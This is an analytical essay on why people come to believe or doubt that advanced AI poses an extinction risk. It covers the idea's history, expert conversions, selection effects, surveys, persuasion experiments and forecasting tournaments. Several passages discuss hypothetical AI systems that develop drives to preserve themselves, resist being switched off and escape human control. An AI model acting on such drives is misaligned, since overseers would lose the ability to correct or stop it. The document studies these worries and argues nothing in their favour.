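Alan Turing, who worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer in 1936, took the possibility seriously. In a talk of about 1951 he said that once machines began to think, they would soon outstrip people, and that at some stage we should expect them to take control as they do in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*. He took the idea partly from Butler, but he had a reason for it that Butler lacked, because his own work suggested that a single kind of machine could carry out any calculation a person could describe exactly. In a broadcast the same year he called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote". Scholars disagree about how much he was joking. He seems to have been more amused than afraid, and he liked the thought of machines humbling intellectuals.

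Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), is a better candidate for independent discovery. In a 1960 article in *Science*, he discussed Arthur Samuel's draughts program, which had learned to beat Samuel. Wiener reasoned that if a machine acts faster than its operators can follow, they may not be able to stop it in time, so they should be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want. Unlike Butler's and Eliot's machines, which outcompete people, Wiener's do harm by carrying out the instructions people give them.

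I. J. Good, a statistician, had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the war. In 1965 he argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines. The first one, he wrote, would be the last invention anyone needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Good wanted to build one and thought human survival depended on doing so soon. According to James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*, Good wrote in 1998 that he suspected "survival" should be replaced with "extinction".

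There were therefore fewer independent discoveries than early figures. Turing had read Butler, and Good had worked with Turing, so by Goldman's rule for counting followers, their agreement adds evidence only to the extent that each had the expertise to check the idea himself. Both could check a great deal, so their agreement is much better evidence than that of disciples would be.

### Yudkowsky's change of mind, and Bostrom

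In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI, to create superhuman AI as quickly as possible. He assumed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what was right and do it. In autobiographical essays published in 2008, he described how he gave up this assumption. He had started to consider, only as a precaution, what would happen if there were no morality that every intelligent mind would discover. He concluded that a machine with some other goal would have no reason to abandon it, however intelligent it became, and that his original plan could have destroyed the world.

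A fearful temperament can't easily explain this, since he was an enthusiast and the new belief ruined his plans. But as an enthusiast he had made the unusual assumption that people could build superhuman machines within a few decades or less, and he kept it when he changed his mind about whether the machines would be kind. Someone who thought such machines were centuries away could have accepted his new argument without feeling alarmed. So his fear probably came from a new consideration, and its urgency from something much more like a prior.

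The philosopher Nick Bostrom had known Yudkowsky's ideas since the late 1990s, when both took part in online discussions among transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to overcome human limits. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is the most influential statement of the worry. He argued that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal, and that almost any goal would give it reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Bostrom brought philosophical care and an Oxford post to the subject, but he and Yudkowsky didn't arrive at the worry independently. Robin Hanson took part in the same discussions but disputed Yudkowsky's account of how suddenly AI would take off.

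### Converts who had leaned the other way

Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which looks for charities that do the most good with each donation. In May 2012 he published a long critique of the Singularity Institute. He argued that the scenario it feared required many specific things to all be true, and that its staff had neglected a safer design, an AI that works as a tool. Such an AI could show people possible answers, as a map program shows routes, without acting on them.

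In September 2016 Karnofsky announced that he had changed his mind. A participant in Ben Garfinkel's 2020 forum discussion, *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, cited this as a change with major practical consequences, because it also led the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to take AI risk more seriously. Karnofsky explained that he had once guessed that AI experts had strong reasons for being unconcerned but weren't bothering to state them. His distinction between tools and agents was his best guess at such a reason. As he got to know the field and saw how its members received *Superintelligence*, he stopped believing they had one.

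Karnofsky changed his mind partly because he came to think that most people in the majority, whose silence he had treated as evidence, had never examined the question. That is a good reason to stop deferring to them, though it doesn't show that the danger is real. He had also grown closer to people who held the belief. In 2016 he announced that his opinion of the effective altruism community, which included many of them, had risen too. His conversion is therefore weaker evidence than a stranger's would be, although it is still impressive because he had criticised the case in public and in detail.

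Geoffrey Hinton had worked on neural networks, the technique behind modern AI, for about fifty years when he left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. In interviews he gave two main reasons. The first was that the new language models contained far more knowledge than any one person, with perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a brain, which suggested that they might have a better way of learning than brains do. The second was that many copies of a model can each learn something different and then share all of it, which people can't do.

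Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, had known the arguments for years but thought they concerned the distant future. In 2023 he said that progress such as ChatGPT had cut his estimate of the time to human-level AI from decades or centuries to between a few years and a few decades. He also wrote that researchers find it hard to accept that their life's work might do great harm, and he thought this had helped keep him from examining the question properly. If he was right, motivated reasoning had lowered at least one expert's estimate of the risk.

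Carlsmith's complaint about people who become alarmed by progress they should have expected doesn't apply to Geoffrey Hinton or Yoshua Bengio, because both said the progress surprised them. But they were mostly surprised by how soon very capable machines might arrive. They had no comparable new result showing that the machines would turn against people, and they still relied largely on older arguments for that part of the case. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, saw the same systems appear and continued to dismiss the fear. Two out of three is a remarkable rate for a belief that had been on the fringe ten years earlier, but the sample is tiny, and people cite it partly because two of the three became worried.

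A fair count would also include people who became less convinced by the arguments. Garfinkel worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, and said that he no longer found the central argument of *Superintelligence* very compelling. He still considered AI safety a high priority, so a survey that measured only whether he was concerned would have missed the change.

### Who keeps reading

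Believers often ask sceptics whether they have engaged with the arguments, and most of the people who know the arguments best do seem to be worried. But suppose people who find an introductory essay unconvincing stop there, the rest read a book, and only those who still agree go on to the technical papers. Most of the people who know the arguments best would then be worried even if the arguments were poor.

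| Stage | Still convinced, if each stage persuades 30% | Still convinced, if each stage persuades 60% |
|---|---|---|
| After the essay | 300 | 600 |
| After the book | 90 | 360 |
| After the papers | 27 | 216 |

Whether the arguments are strong or weak, everyone left after the third stage believes them. The strength of the arguments affects how many people are left, but an outsider can't judge the arguments from that number without knowing how many people started, and nobody kept count. People who drop out also stop attending the conferences and applying for the jobs, so newcomers rarely meet them.

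One reply is that the process should eventually correct itself, because even readers who meet a bad case's best arguments first will later reach the weak ones, and the most thorough readers should then be the ones who leave. That is plausible for people who keep reading out of curiosity, but much less so for people who by then have a career and friends in the field. A better reply is that well-informed sceptics exist. Garfinkel named Hanson and Katja Grace as people who had written good critiques more than a decade earlier. Such sceptics tend to think humanity will probably survive advanced AI, but few think the subject is a waste of time.

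This filter makes "nearly everyone who has studied this is worried" much weaker evidence than it sounds. It gives an outsider no reason to think that the worried people are wrong, because it also operates on environmentalists, campaigners against abortion and theologians, some of whom must be right about some things.

Some members of the community also relied heavily on each other. A participant in the 2020 discussion recalled that around 2016 people would spend a long time interpreting brief, cryptic remarks they had heard third-hand. At one point people were excited that "people at OpenAI had short timelines", meaning that they expected very powerful AI soon, although nobody seemed sure who these people were or how soon they meant. Garfinkel agreed that there had been too much deference. He added that the prominent people members deferred to were often more uncertain and more hopeful than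 members thought.

### Which arguments people look for

In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023), the forecaster Nuño Sempere applied the complaint to arguments rather than people. He argued that intelligent people had spent years looking for reasons to think AI dangerous, while no group of similar size had spent as long looking for reasons to think it safe. The worried people also ran the courses and fellowships that introduced students to the subject, so their arguments reached more people.

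A simplified case shows how much this could matter. Suppose there are 20 good arguments on each side, each of which should multiply or divide the odds by 1.5. All 40 together cancel out. But if the community has found 16 on its own side and critics have found only 4 on theirs, a listener who hears all 20 and weighs each one correctly will multiply her odds on the community's view by about 130. Her mistake is to treat the arguments she heard as a fair sample of all the arguments, though nobody has deceived her.

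She can't fix this by ignoring arguments altogether, since a lopsided search can still find something true. Szilard searched much harder for elements that would sustain a chain reaction than anyone searched for reasons why none would. Critics also need fewer arguments than believers if one of theirs is decisive, as Bethe's calculation was against the fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. AI companies have had the money and the motive to find such an argument. Nobody has produced one that is generally accepted, which is some evidence for the worried side, though the question may just be too vague for a decisive answer either way.

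Someone could test the arguments for AI risk by paying capable people to spend a year building the best case against them, then seeing how believers respond.

### Worry about what nobody can rule out

Garfinkel offered a further explanation in *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*. The dangers that most concern people who study existential risk tend to be the hardest to analyse. Climate researchers can use tested models, records of past warming and well-defined quantities such as temperature. People who study AI risk have to rely on analogies, present systems that may differ greatly from future ones, and ambiguous words such as "intelligence" and "objectives". In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord ranked AI as the largest risk and also called it "the most speculative case for a major risk in this book".

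Garfinkel compared the situation to two slot machines, each with a 10% chance of being the kind that pays out. A player can look up the first machine's model number, and will probably learn that it never pays. If so, the player should prefer the second machine, which has no markings and therefore still has a 10% chance. With six such machines, five of which can be looked up, there is a 59% chance that all five are duds and only the unmarked one is left. In the same way, a community that considers six alarming possibilities could easily end up devoted to the one it couldn't investigate.

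He didn't think this made the community irrational. A person can coherently believe that she would probably worry less about AI if she understood it better, and still worry about it more than about climate change, because she can't rule out that better understanding would make the risk look worse. But her focus on AI is a poor indication of whether she has found strong evidence that it is dangerous.

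Garfinkel also suspected that some people start with a probability near 50% that AI will kill everyone. He noticed that they ask how the world would look different if this weren't going to happen, as if their estimate should stay high until evidence lowers it. A commenter argued that 50% might not be an unreasonable starting point, because if people are going to create something more powerful than themselves, that is worrying in itself.

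This defence is partly a consideration, because someone who had never thought about machines more powerful than people would learn something from it. The figure of 50% has less support because, as with the square of unknown size, it depends on how one divides the possibilities. Spreading probability evenly over extinction, survival without control, and survival with control gives extinction 33%.

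### What a Victorian could have known

The forum post *AI Doomerism in 1879* reprints Eliot's chapter. A commenter there argued that if a novelist could foresee the core of the worry before anyone had built an electronic computer, the worry can't depend much on how modern AI works. The commenter suggested that it might come from a general feeling that artificial life is cold, dangerous and bad.

Another participant replied that Leonardo da Vinci tried to design a flying machine without understanding aerodynamics, but that this doesn't show the Wright brothers' confidence had nothing to do with aerodynamics. Szilard's case is similar, since H. G. Wells had imagined atomic bombs long before anyone discovered fission. The commenter answered that Eliot could at most have shown that disaster was possible, whereas many people now call it likely. If a Victorian could also have given these people's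 reasons for calling it likely, the technical details don't explain why the two sides disagree.

The other participant replied that Victorians also said that machines are tools and that tools always serve their owners, so one could equally dismiss today's technical optimism as an old intuition. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that an idea's age discredits it, but it doesn't refute the commenter's narrower claim, which the same participant partly conceded. They understood modern machine learning well and reported that it hadn't shifted their overall concern much in either direction. They also pointed out that Yudkowsky and others had formed their views 10 or 20 years earlier and didn't claim to have got them from current systems.

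Both sides can be right, because the chance of a catastrophe depends on whether people build superhuman machines and on what happens if they do. Suppose that in 1995 Nora and Paul both thought there was a 5% chance of such machines by 2050. Nora thought the machines would cause a catastrophe 40% of the time, and Paul 0.2% of the time, so her overall estimate was 2% and his was 0.01%. Thirty years of progress then led both of them to raise the chance of the machines to 80%, which puts Nora's overall estimate at 32% and Paul's at 0.16%. Progress in AI explains the whole increase in Nora's estimate, but it doesn't explain why hers is 200 times Paul's, because it was already 200 times his in 1995.

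Evidence from real systems could in principle change the 40% and the 0.2% too, for example by showing whether AI systems pursue goals that nobody gave them. It would bring Nora's and Paul's estimates together only if they agreed beforehand on what such behaviour in a weak system implies about a strong one, which is the kind of agreement Dora and Emil lacked.

### Arguments that changed while the conclusion stayed

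*Superintelligence* focused mostly on a scenario in which a single project pulls far ahead of the rest of the world with a machine whose goal is slightly wrong. Later writers put more weight on training methods that might produce goals the designers never chose, or on people gradually handing over decisions until they can't take them back. Critics find this shift suspicious because they think no one would have needed new arguments if the old ones had been sound.

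Garfinkel was also puzzled by the shift. As he remembered it, many members around 2017 thought that the risk was very high and that powerful AI would arrive soon and suddenly. By 2020 they had become less sure of all this and worried about a wider range of problems. He didn't think new evidence could fully explain the change, because several of the arguments that caused it were old or could have been made much earlier. He thought, for example, that an influential 2018 essay by the researcher Paul Christiano arguing against a sudden takeoff could have appeared in the mid-2000s. Garfinkel concluded that the community had made a reasoning mistake, either before the shift or during it.

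Others in the discussion remembered things differently. Wei Dai said that he and others had noticed problems with the classic arguments years before, and had been pessimistic for other reasons. Another participant doubted that many individuals had changed their minds. In his experience, people who had held a considered view in 2017 mostly still held it, and the average view had shifted because younger researchers with different views had arrived. He attributed their views to their training in machine learning, but one of them corrected him. That researcher and at least two of the others had trained in other fields, and had taken up machine learning because they disagreed with MIRI's approach.

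Switching arguments is suspicious only when a person's confidence doesn't change too. Someone whose estimate rose from 2.4% to 20% because of one argument should return to 2.4% if she decides that the argument is worthless, and stay there until she finds another. If she stays at 20%, her belief never depended on the argument. The participant remembers people whose views hardly moved, which fits the explanation from priors fairly well, at least for long-standing members. That explanation fits the newcomers less well, because some of them rejected the older reasoning and became worried anyway.

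Defenders can reply that people are often right about a danger before they are right about how it works. Sailors knew that long voyages caused scurvy because they had seen shipmates die of it, while doctors blamed it on bad air, damp and idleness in turn. But nobody has observed an AI catastrophe of the kind in dispute, so when an argument for expecting one fails, there are no cases to show that the danger is real.

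### The spread of the worry since 2023

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The worry had long since spread beyond a few forums and institutes by July 2026, when an employees' letter called *Pacing the Frontier* appeared.

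The dates suggest that visible progress did more than argument to bring the newcomers in. Bostrom's book had been available for nearly nine years when Hinton left Google, and the main arguments hadn't changed enough in the preceding months to explain why he and Bengio spoke up when they did. But anyone could now hold a conversation with a machine. This progress can't have been enough on its own, because a fluent chatbot doesn't in itself suggest extinction, and someone who had never heard the arguments might have expected only better software. Most newcomers probably needed the arguments to see the danger and the chatbots to believe it was near.

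Some of the spread had little to do with evidence. After Hinton spoke out, researchers who already worried in private could say so with less risk to their reputations, which made the number of believers appear to grow faster than it did. Talking to a machine also makes powerful AI much easier to imagine, and that alone would raise people's estimates of its likelihood, through the availability heuristic.

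Employees of AI companies are in some ways excellent witnesses. They may see systems before the public does, and they often have a financial interest in faster progress, so warning about it goes against their own interests. However, some of them took their jobs because they were already worried. Several of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI with safety among their concerns, and they attracted colleagues who shared that concern. A letter from such employees may therefore exist partly because members of the original community now work at AI companies. To judge how much new evidence it provides, an outsider would need to know how many signatories were unconcerned when they were hired, and what they saw that changed their minds.

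The wider support makes it much harder to dismiss the worry on the grounds that almost no experts share it, but it doesn't show that the early believers were right. If the number of supporters settled the question, they would have been wrong in 2005, when hardly anyone agreed with them, even though the core of their argument was much the same. Garfinkel recalls that many experts in the 1960s and 70s took the book *The Population Bomb* seriously, yet overpopulation turned out not to be a major threat to human survival.

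## Surveys and persuasion trials on AI risk

Many people doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe, but their doubt is weak evidence against the risk if they have never heard the arguments for it. Researchers have tried to find out whether doubters know these arguments by asking experts what they know, and by presenting the arguments to people to see whether they change their minds.

### What sceptical experts know

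*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academics. The experts rated how well they knew eight terms, four from machine learning and four from AI safety, and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI.

Field describes two clusters of belief. In the first, AI is a controllable tool, future systems will have no goals of their own, people can always switch them off, and talk of catastrophe is overblown. In the second, AI is an uncontrollable agent, advanced systems will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and researchers should worry about catastrophe. The evidence for these clusters is that people who agree with one statement in a cluster tend to agree with the others. That would also happen if most experts were somewhere in between, so it doesn't show that experts form two camps. Some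 fit neither description. 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both.

The table gives the share of experts who had never heard of a term or had only heard of it.

| Term | Rough meaning | All experts | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Getting AI to pursue human values and interests reliably | 33% | 30% |
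| Scalable oversight | Keeping control of systems more capable than people | 58% | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence | Different goals leading to the same subgoals | 63% | 70% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Having AI do what people would want if they were wiser | 77% | 80% |
| Machine learning algorithms | Methods by which computers learn from data | 0% | 0% |
| Logistic regression | A simple method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes | 2% | 0% |
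| Empirical risk minimisation | Choosing the model with the smallest average error on the data | 43% | 26% |
| Markov random fields | A way to represent how variables depend on each other | 41% | 44% |

Instrumental convergence, the most important of the safety terms here, is the idea in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that almost any goal would give a machine reasons to preserve itself. Field writes in his abstract that only 21% of the experts had heard of it, but in his results 21% is the share who knew the term fairly well or well. Another 16% knew a little about it, and an unknown number of the remaining 63% had at least heard of it.

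Someone can also know an idea without knowing its name. Just over half the experts agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI. At least 14% must therefore have accepted something close to instrumental convergence, though they were unfamiliar with the term.

Experts who knew the term better were less inclined to call the risks overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. Squaring the correlation shows that about 5% of the variation in their answers was associated with familiarity. An expert one standard deviation more familiar with the term would score, on average, about a quarter of a point lower on the five-point agreement scale. Even if familiarity caused this whole difference, it would explain very little of the disagreement among experts.

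Concern about AI risk may also lead people to read about it. AI safety researchers made up about a tenth of the sample, and their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. They know the terms because of their work, and some of them probably chose that work because they were already worried. Even a group this small could produce much of the −0.23 correlation, so calculating it without them would be more informative.

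Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from disagreement with its premises. But he also found that the most concerned experts were slightly less familiar with machine learning. A sceptic could use the same reasoning to attribute these experts' concern to not knowing enough about how AI systems work.

### Five minutes of reading

Concern can't cause the reading if chance decides who reads what. Field gave each participant one of four passages at random:

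- an excerpt by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, summarising fears about alignment
- an essay by Bill Joy about the dangers of technology, mostly other than AI
- a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner
- a *Wired* article about AI that mentioned no existential risk, for comparison

When participants rated the nine statements again afterwards, they were slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to rule out chance. None of the three warnings was clearly more persuasive than the *Wired* article.

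The experiment was too small to support Field's view that this result shows how firmly the two worldviews are established. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each passage. The final answers of two groups that size would have to differ by about 0.7 points on the five-point scale to stand out from chance. Comparing each person's answers before and after the reading is more sensitive, but a real effect from an excerpt that takes less than five minutes to read could still go undetected in a sample this small.

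The written comments are more informative than the averages. One reader objected that a passage simply extended a line on a graph, and that doing the same with the shrinking size of transistors would eventually make them impossibly small. That reader understood the argument and rejected a specific step in it, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain that kind of doubt, whether or not the objection is a good one.

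### Longer conversations with researchers

Field took his nine statements from interviews by Vael Gates, who spoke to 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, before ChatGPT appeared. Gates found 92 of them through papers submitted to two leading machine-learning conferences, so few are likely to have been especially interested in catastrophe. Of all the researchers interviewed, 76% had heard of AI safety in some form and 41% had heard of AI alignment.

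Gates put two arguments to the researchers. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from switching them off. The researchers split fairly evenly on each. Those who rejected the second mostly said that nobody would give a system goals that had this effect, or that people or other AI systems would be watching it. Some who rejected the first expected testing to catch problems before release. The researchers who gave these answers had heard the argument they were rejecting, although many may have thought of their answer on the spot.

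Gates asked 58 of the researchers whether they had changed their minds about anything during the conversation, and 24 said yes. Five or six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% had done something new at work because of it. Gates tended not to ask the first question of people who seemed frustrated or unlikely to have changed their minds, which would raise the share who said yes. A "lasting effect" can also be small, and it need not be an increase in worry.

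At some point in their interviews, 30 researchers said that nobody would ever build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Gates defined only loosely. Nine of them also estimated when it might arrive. Gates and a colleague checked four of these cases, and in all four the estimate came later in the conversation, so a confident "never" was sometimes only a first reaction. Researchers who accepted either argument were also quite likely to think that AGI would come. Someone who doesn't expect AGI has little reason to consider what goals it would have.

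### An evening at Harvard

The clearest record of people changing their minds comes from an audience that had chosen to attend a talk about extinction. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, polled people at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections he had gathered beforehand. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

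About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered anonymous polls both before and after. The main question asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, if AI companies went ahead largely unimpeded. People chose from seven ranges, and the median answer moved from the range centred on 50% to the one centred on 70%. The width of the ranges makes this change look bigger than it was. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 gave the same answer both times.

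| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Roughly this pattern would appear if the talk contained considerations that were new to some people and familiar to others. It would also appear if Soares were simply a persuasive speaker, since people who know little about a subject are also the easiest to mislead.

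The estimates people arrived with are harder to explain. Attendees who had heard a great deal about the subject began at about the same level as those who had heard a little. If the arguments raise people's estimates and the effect lasts, the well-read attendees should have started higher. Those who had heard only a little already gave figures around 50% before Soares spoke. They must have got most of that from somewhere else, perhaps the news, general unease, or the instruction to imagine companies going ahead unimpeded. Selection could be hiding a lasting effect, though. Newcomers who choose to attend a talk about human extinction are probably more alarmed than most newcomers, while well-read people might attend out of professional interest.

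The study had no control group, so it can't show how much people's answers would have changed after an hour of some other talk. Attendees may have felt that a higher figure was expected of them, although the polling was anonymous. Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only after the event, when someone impressed by the talk might decide that she had known only a little beforehand. Another 40 people answered the first poll but not the second. If they were mostly unimpressed, the remaining 89 look more persuadable than the whole audience was.

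The speaker and the moderator wrote the study, and Soares in particular has an interest in showing that the talk worked. But they reported that no expert moved towards his view, and they acknowledged the self-selection and the social pressure. A replication by someone with no stake in the book would be more useful than further analysis of these 89 people.

Kestin and Soares give a likelihood ratio of 512 to 1 for the group with little familiarity. Nine of those 15 people changed their answers, and all nine moved upwards. If up and down had been equally likely, the chance of that would be 1 in 2^9, or 1 in 512. This is good evidence that the event changed people's answers, but not that the argument was sound. As with the ten newcomers to the dam dispute, conversions are weak evidence for an argument if the people were already leaning towards its conclusion.

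### What the large surveys measure

Far more researchers have answered the surveys that Katja Grace leads, which took place in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. Their median answer to the question that the Harvard poll later adapted was 5%, and the mean was 16.2%. The question did not ask them to assume that companies would go ahead unimpeded.

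AI Impacts carried out the latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the median had doubled to 10% and the average was 18.3%. The doubling overstates the change in opinion, because people usually answer such questions in round numbers and the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few people change their answers. Across the three versions of the question in the latest round, 51% gave at least 10%, so the median only just reached 10%. The average rose by about two percentage points.

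These answers may not reflect much prior thought. The survey's forecast for an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, but its forecast for an even chance of every occupation being automated was 2098. The definitions differ, but an occupation consists of tasks, and AI Impacts can't fully explain the 56-year gap. Researchers who had thought the matter through would probably have given more consistent dates. If many respondents were guessing about automation, they may also have been guessing about extinction.

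Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that, when asked an open question, only 3% of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry, and that it wasn't among the ten most common concerns. This doesn't contradict the 10% figure, as Portfolio points out, since someone can take an extreme risk seriously and still worry more about other things from day to day. But it suggests that many researchers gave a probability of extinction mainly because they were asked for one.

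Portfolio doesn't break down the latest round's estimates by how much each respondent had thought about the subject beforehand. Such a breakdown would be useful but hard to interpret. Suppose people who had thought about it a great deal gave 15% and the rest gave 5%. Thinking might have raised the first group's estimates, or a high estimate might have given them a reason to keep thinking, as with the readers who go from essay to book to technical paper only if each one convinces them. To separate these explanations, AI Impacts would have to ask the same people again after some of them had studied the arguments.

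Only about a tenth of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2024 replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues the survey drew its names from. Interviews with insiders don't fill that gap well. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes a series by the non-profit Palisade Research, in which twelve current and former employees of three such companies talk about the danger. One puts the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and another at 10% or more. But Palisade found interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that members of safety teams are overrepresented.

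### Where informed people disagree

Lack of exposure can't explain a dispute between two people who both know the arguments well. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) examined what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast have said about AI risk. They used language models to break each guest's reasoning into premises, including unstated ones, and to label each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value. The models then compared pairs of one optimist and one pessimist to find the premises on which the two contradict each other. A root disagreement is one that would remain if the two sides settled all the others.

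For existential risk, this produced more than 7,000 pairs of conflicting arguments. Definitions make up the small remainder of each column.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks nobody can permanently control a superintelligent machine. The two disagree about whether capabilities will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, whether well-behaved AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable, and whether the countermeasures that followed earlier technologies are a guide to dangers that allow no second chance.

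Few of the disagreements are about current facts, which is some evidence against the explanation that one side knows important facts about present AI systems that the other doesn't. The two sides may still differ in more than their priors, because a consideration can also be an argument about how something works. LeCun may have seen a reason to expect failures to be recoverable that Yampolskiy has missed, or the reverse. But these are claims about machines that nobody has built, so a person's starting assumptions can greatly influence which of them seem plausible.

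Across all the AI topics, pessimistic conclusions rested on more premises than optimistic ones, an average of 5.85 compared with 5.47. This fits the Forecasting Research Institute's finding that worried people give more weight to arguments with many steps. However, the difference is small, and Koçak and colleagues think pessimists may simply have felt a greater need to argue their case.

The method is limited because one host chose the guests, most of the pairs never spoke to each other, and what people say in an interview may not be what convinced them. Language models also did the labelling. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and found none were invented, but it is harder to check whether a claim is about causes or about the future.

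### What a conversion can show

People seem to respond to evidence, at least in some settings. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested conversations in which an AI system tries to talk people out of conspiracy theories. The system was clearly less effective when it was told to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments. Telling it to be brief roughly halved the length of its replies but made no clear difference to how persuasive it was. So the effect probably depends more on the facts the system offers than on how much it says.

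But a listener who can't check the facts may respond to false ones too, as Alexander did when he read Velikovsky. Newcomers to AI risk often can't check the facts either, particularly when the argument is about machines that don't exist yet.

How strongly a conversion counts as evidence therefore depends on how often an equally polished argument for something false would produce one. Suppose a sound case moves newcomers upwards 60% of the time. If a polished but unsound case does so 55% of the time, nine upward moves among 15 people favour the case being sound by less than 1.1 to 1. If an unsound case works only 10% of the time, the same result favours soundness by about 78,000 to 1, provided that the 15 people react independently. We can't tell from the Harvard poll which situation is closer to the truth, because nobody gave the same audience a polished argument for something false.

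A trial could measure this directly. Researchers would recruit people without telling them the subject, so that alarm about AI didn't affect who joined. They would randomly assign participants to read the case for AI risk, the best case against it, an equally well-written case for a danger that specialists have since ruled out, or nothing relevant. They would record everyone's estimate of the odds beforehand, straight afterwards and again some months later. If the AI case changed people's estimates much more than the discredited one did, and the change persisted after they read the best objections, that would be evidence that the AI case contained something worth knowing. Nobody appears to have published a trial of this kind.

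People who have never heard the claim are also becoming hard to find. Only one of the 89 at Harvard had heard nothing about it. In a September 2026 Politico poll of 2,064 American adults, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Most respondents have probably heard the conclusion without studying the argument, so a trial would now have to measure what the argument adds to a fear many people already have.

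## Structured debates and forecasts that have come due

A five-minute passage or an evening's talk is too short to show whether people who know both sides' arguments well would still disagree after months of discussion. The Forecasting Research Institute has run two projects that come closer. In 2022 it held a large forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, and in 2023 it gathered a smaller group to find out why people disagreed so much about AI. Some of the tournament's predictions have since come due, so we can compare them with what happened.

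### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. The call for participants, *Participate in the hybrid forecasting persuasion tournament*, described plans to team superforecasters with specialists in subjects such as AI, biosecurity, climate and nuclear war. The questions looked ahead from under three years to more than thirty. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists 169 participants, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts. Other accounts reverse the two numbers, but the difference is too small to matter here.

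In four stages, participants made forecasts alone, discussed them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, joined teams that mixed the two groups, and read another team's reasoning. In 2022, the institute could not yet reward accuracy on questions about 2100, so it offered bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted what other participants would say.

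The table gives the median estimates for the period to 2100. A catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Gap in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.5 times |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6.3 times |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% | 6.3 times |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8.1 times |
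| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.5 times |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the two groups as furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, which is true in percentage points. But a commenter there quoted the medians for nuclear extinction, and in odds that gap is nearly as wide as the one for AI. AI and nuclear specialists may each know something special about their own field, but it would be a coincidence if both kinds of knowledge multiplied the odds by about the same amount. A general difference in outlook would explain the similar gaps more simply.

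Individual answers also fit this explanation, since people who gave higher estimates of the danger from AI tended to give higher estimates for biological and nuclear dangers. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) concludes that the experts are probably too pessimistic. People who are too pessimistic about catastrophes in general are more likely to study them, and they seldom learn from their work that they were wrong.

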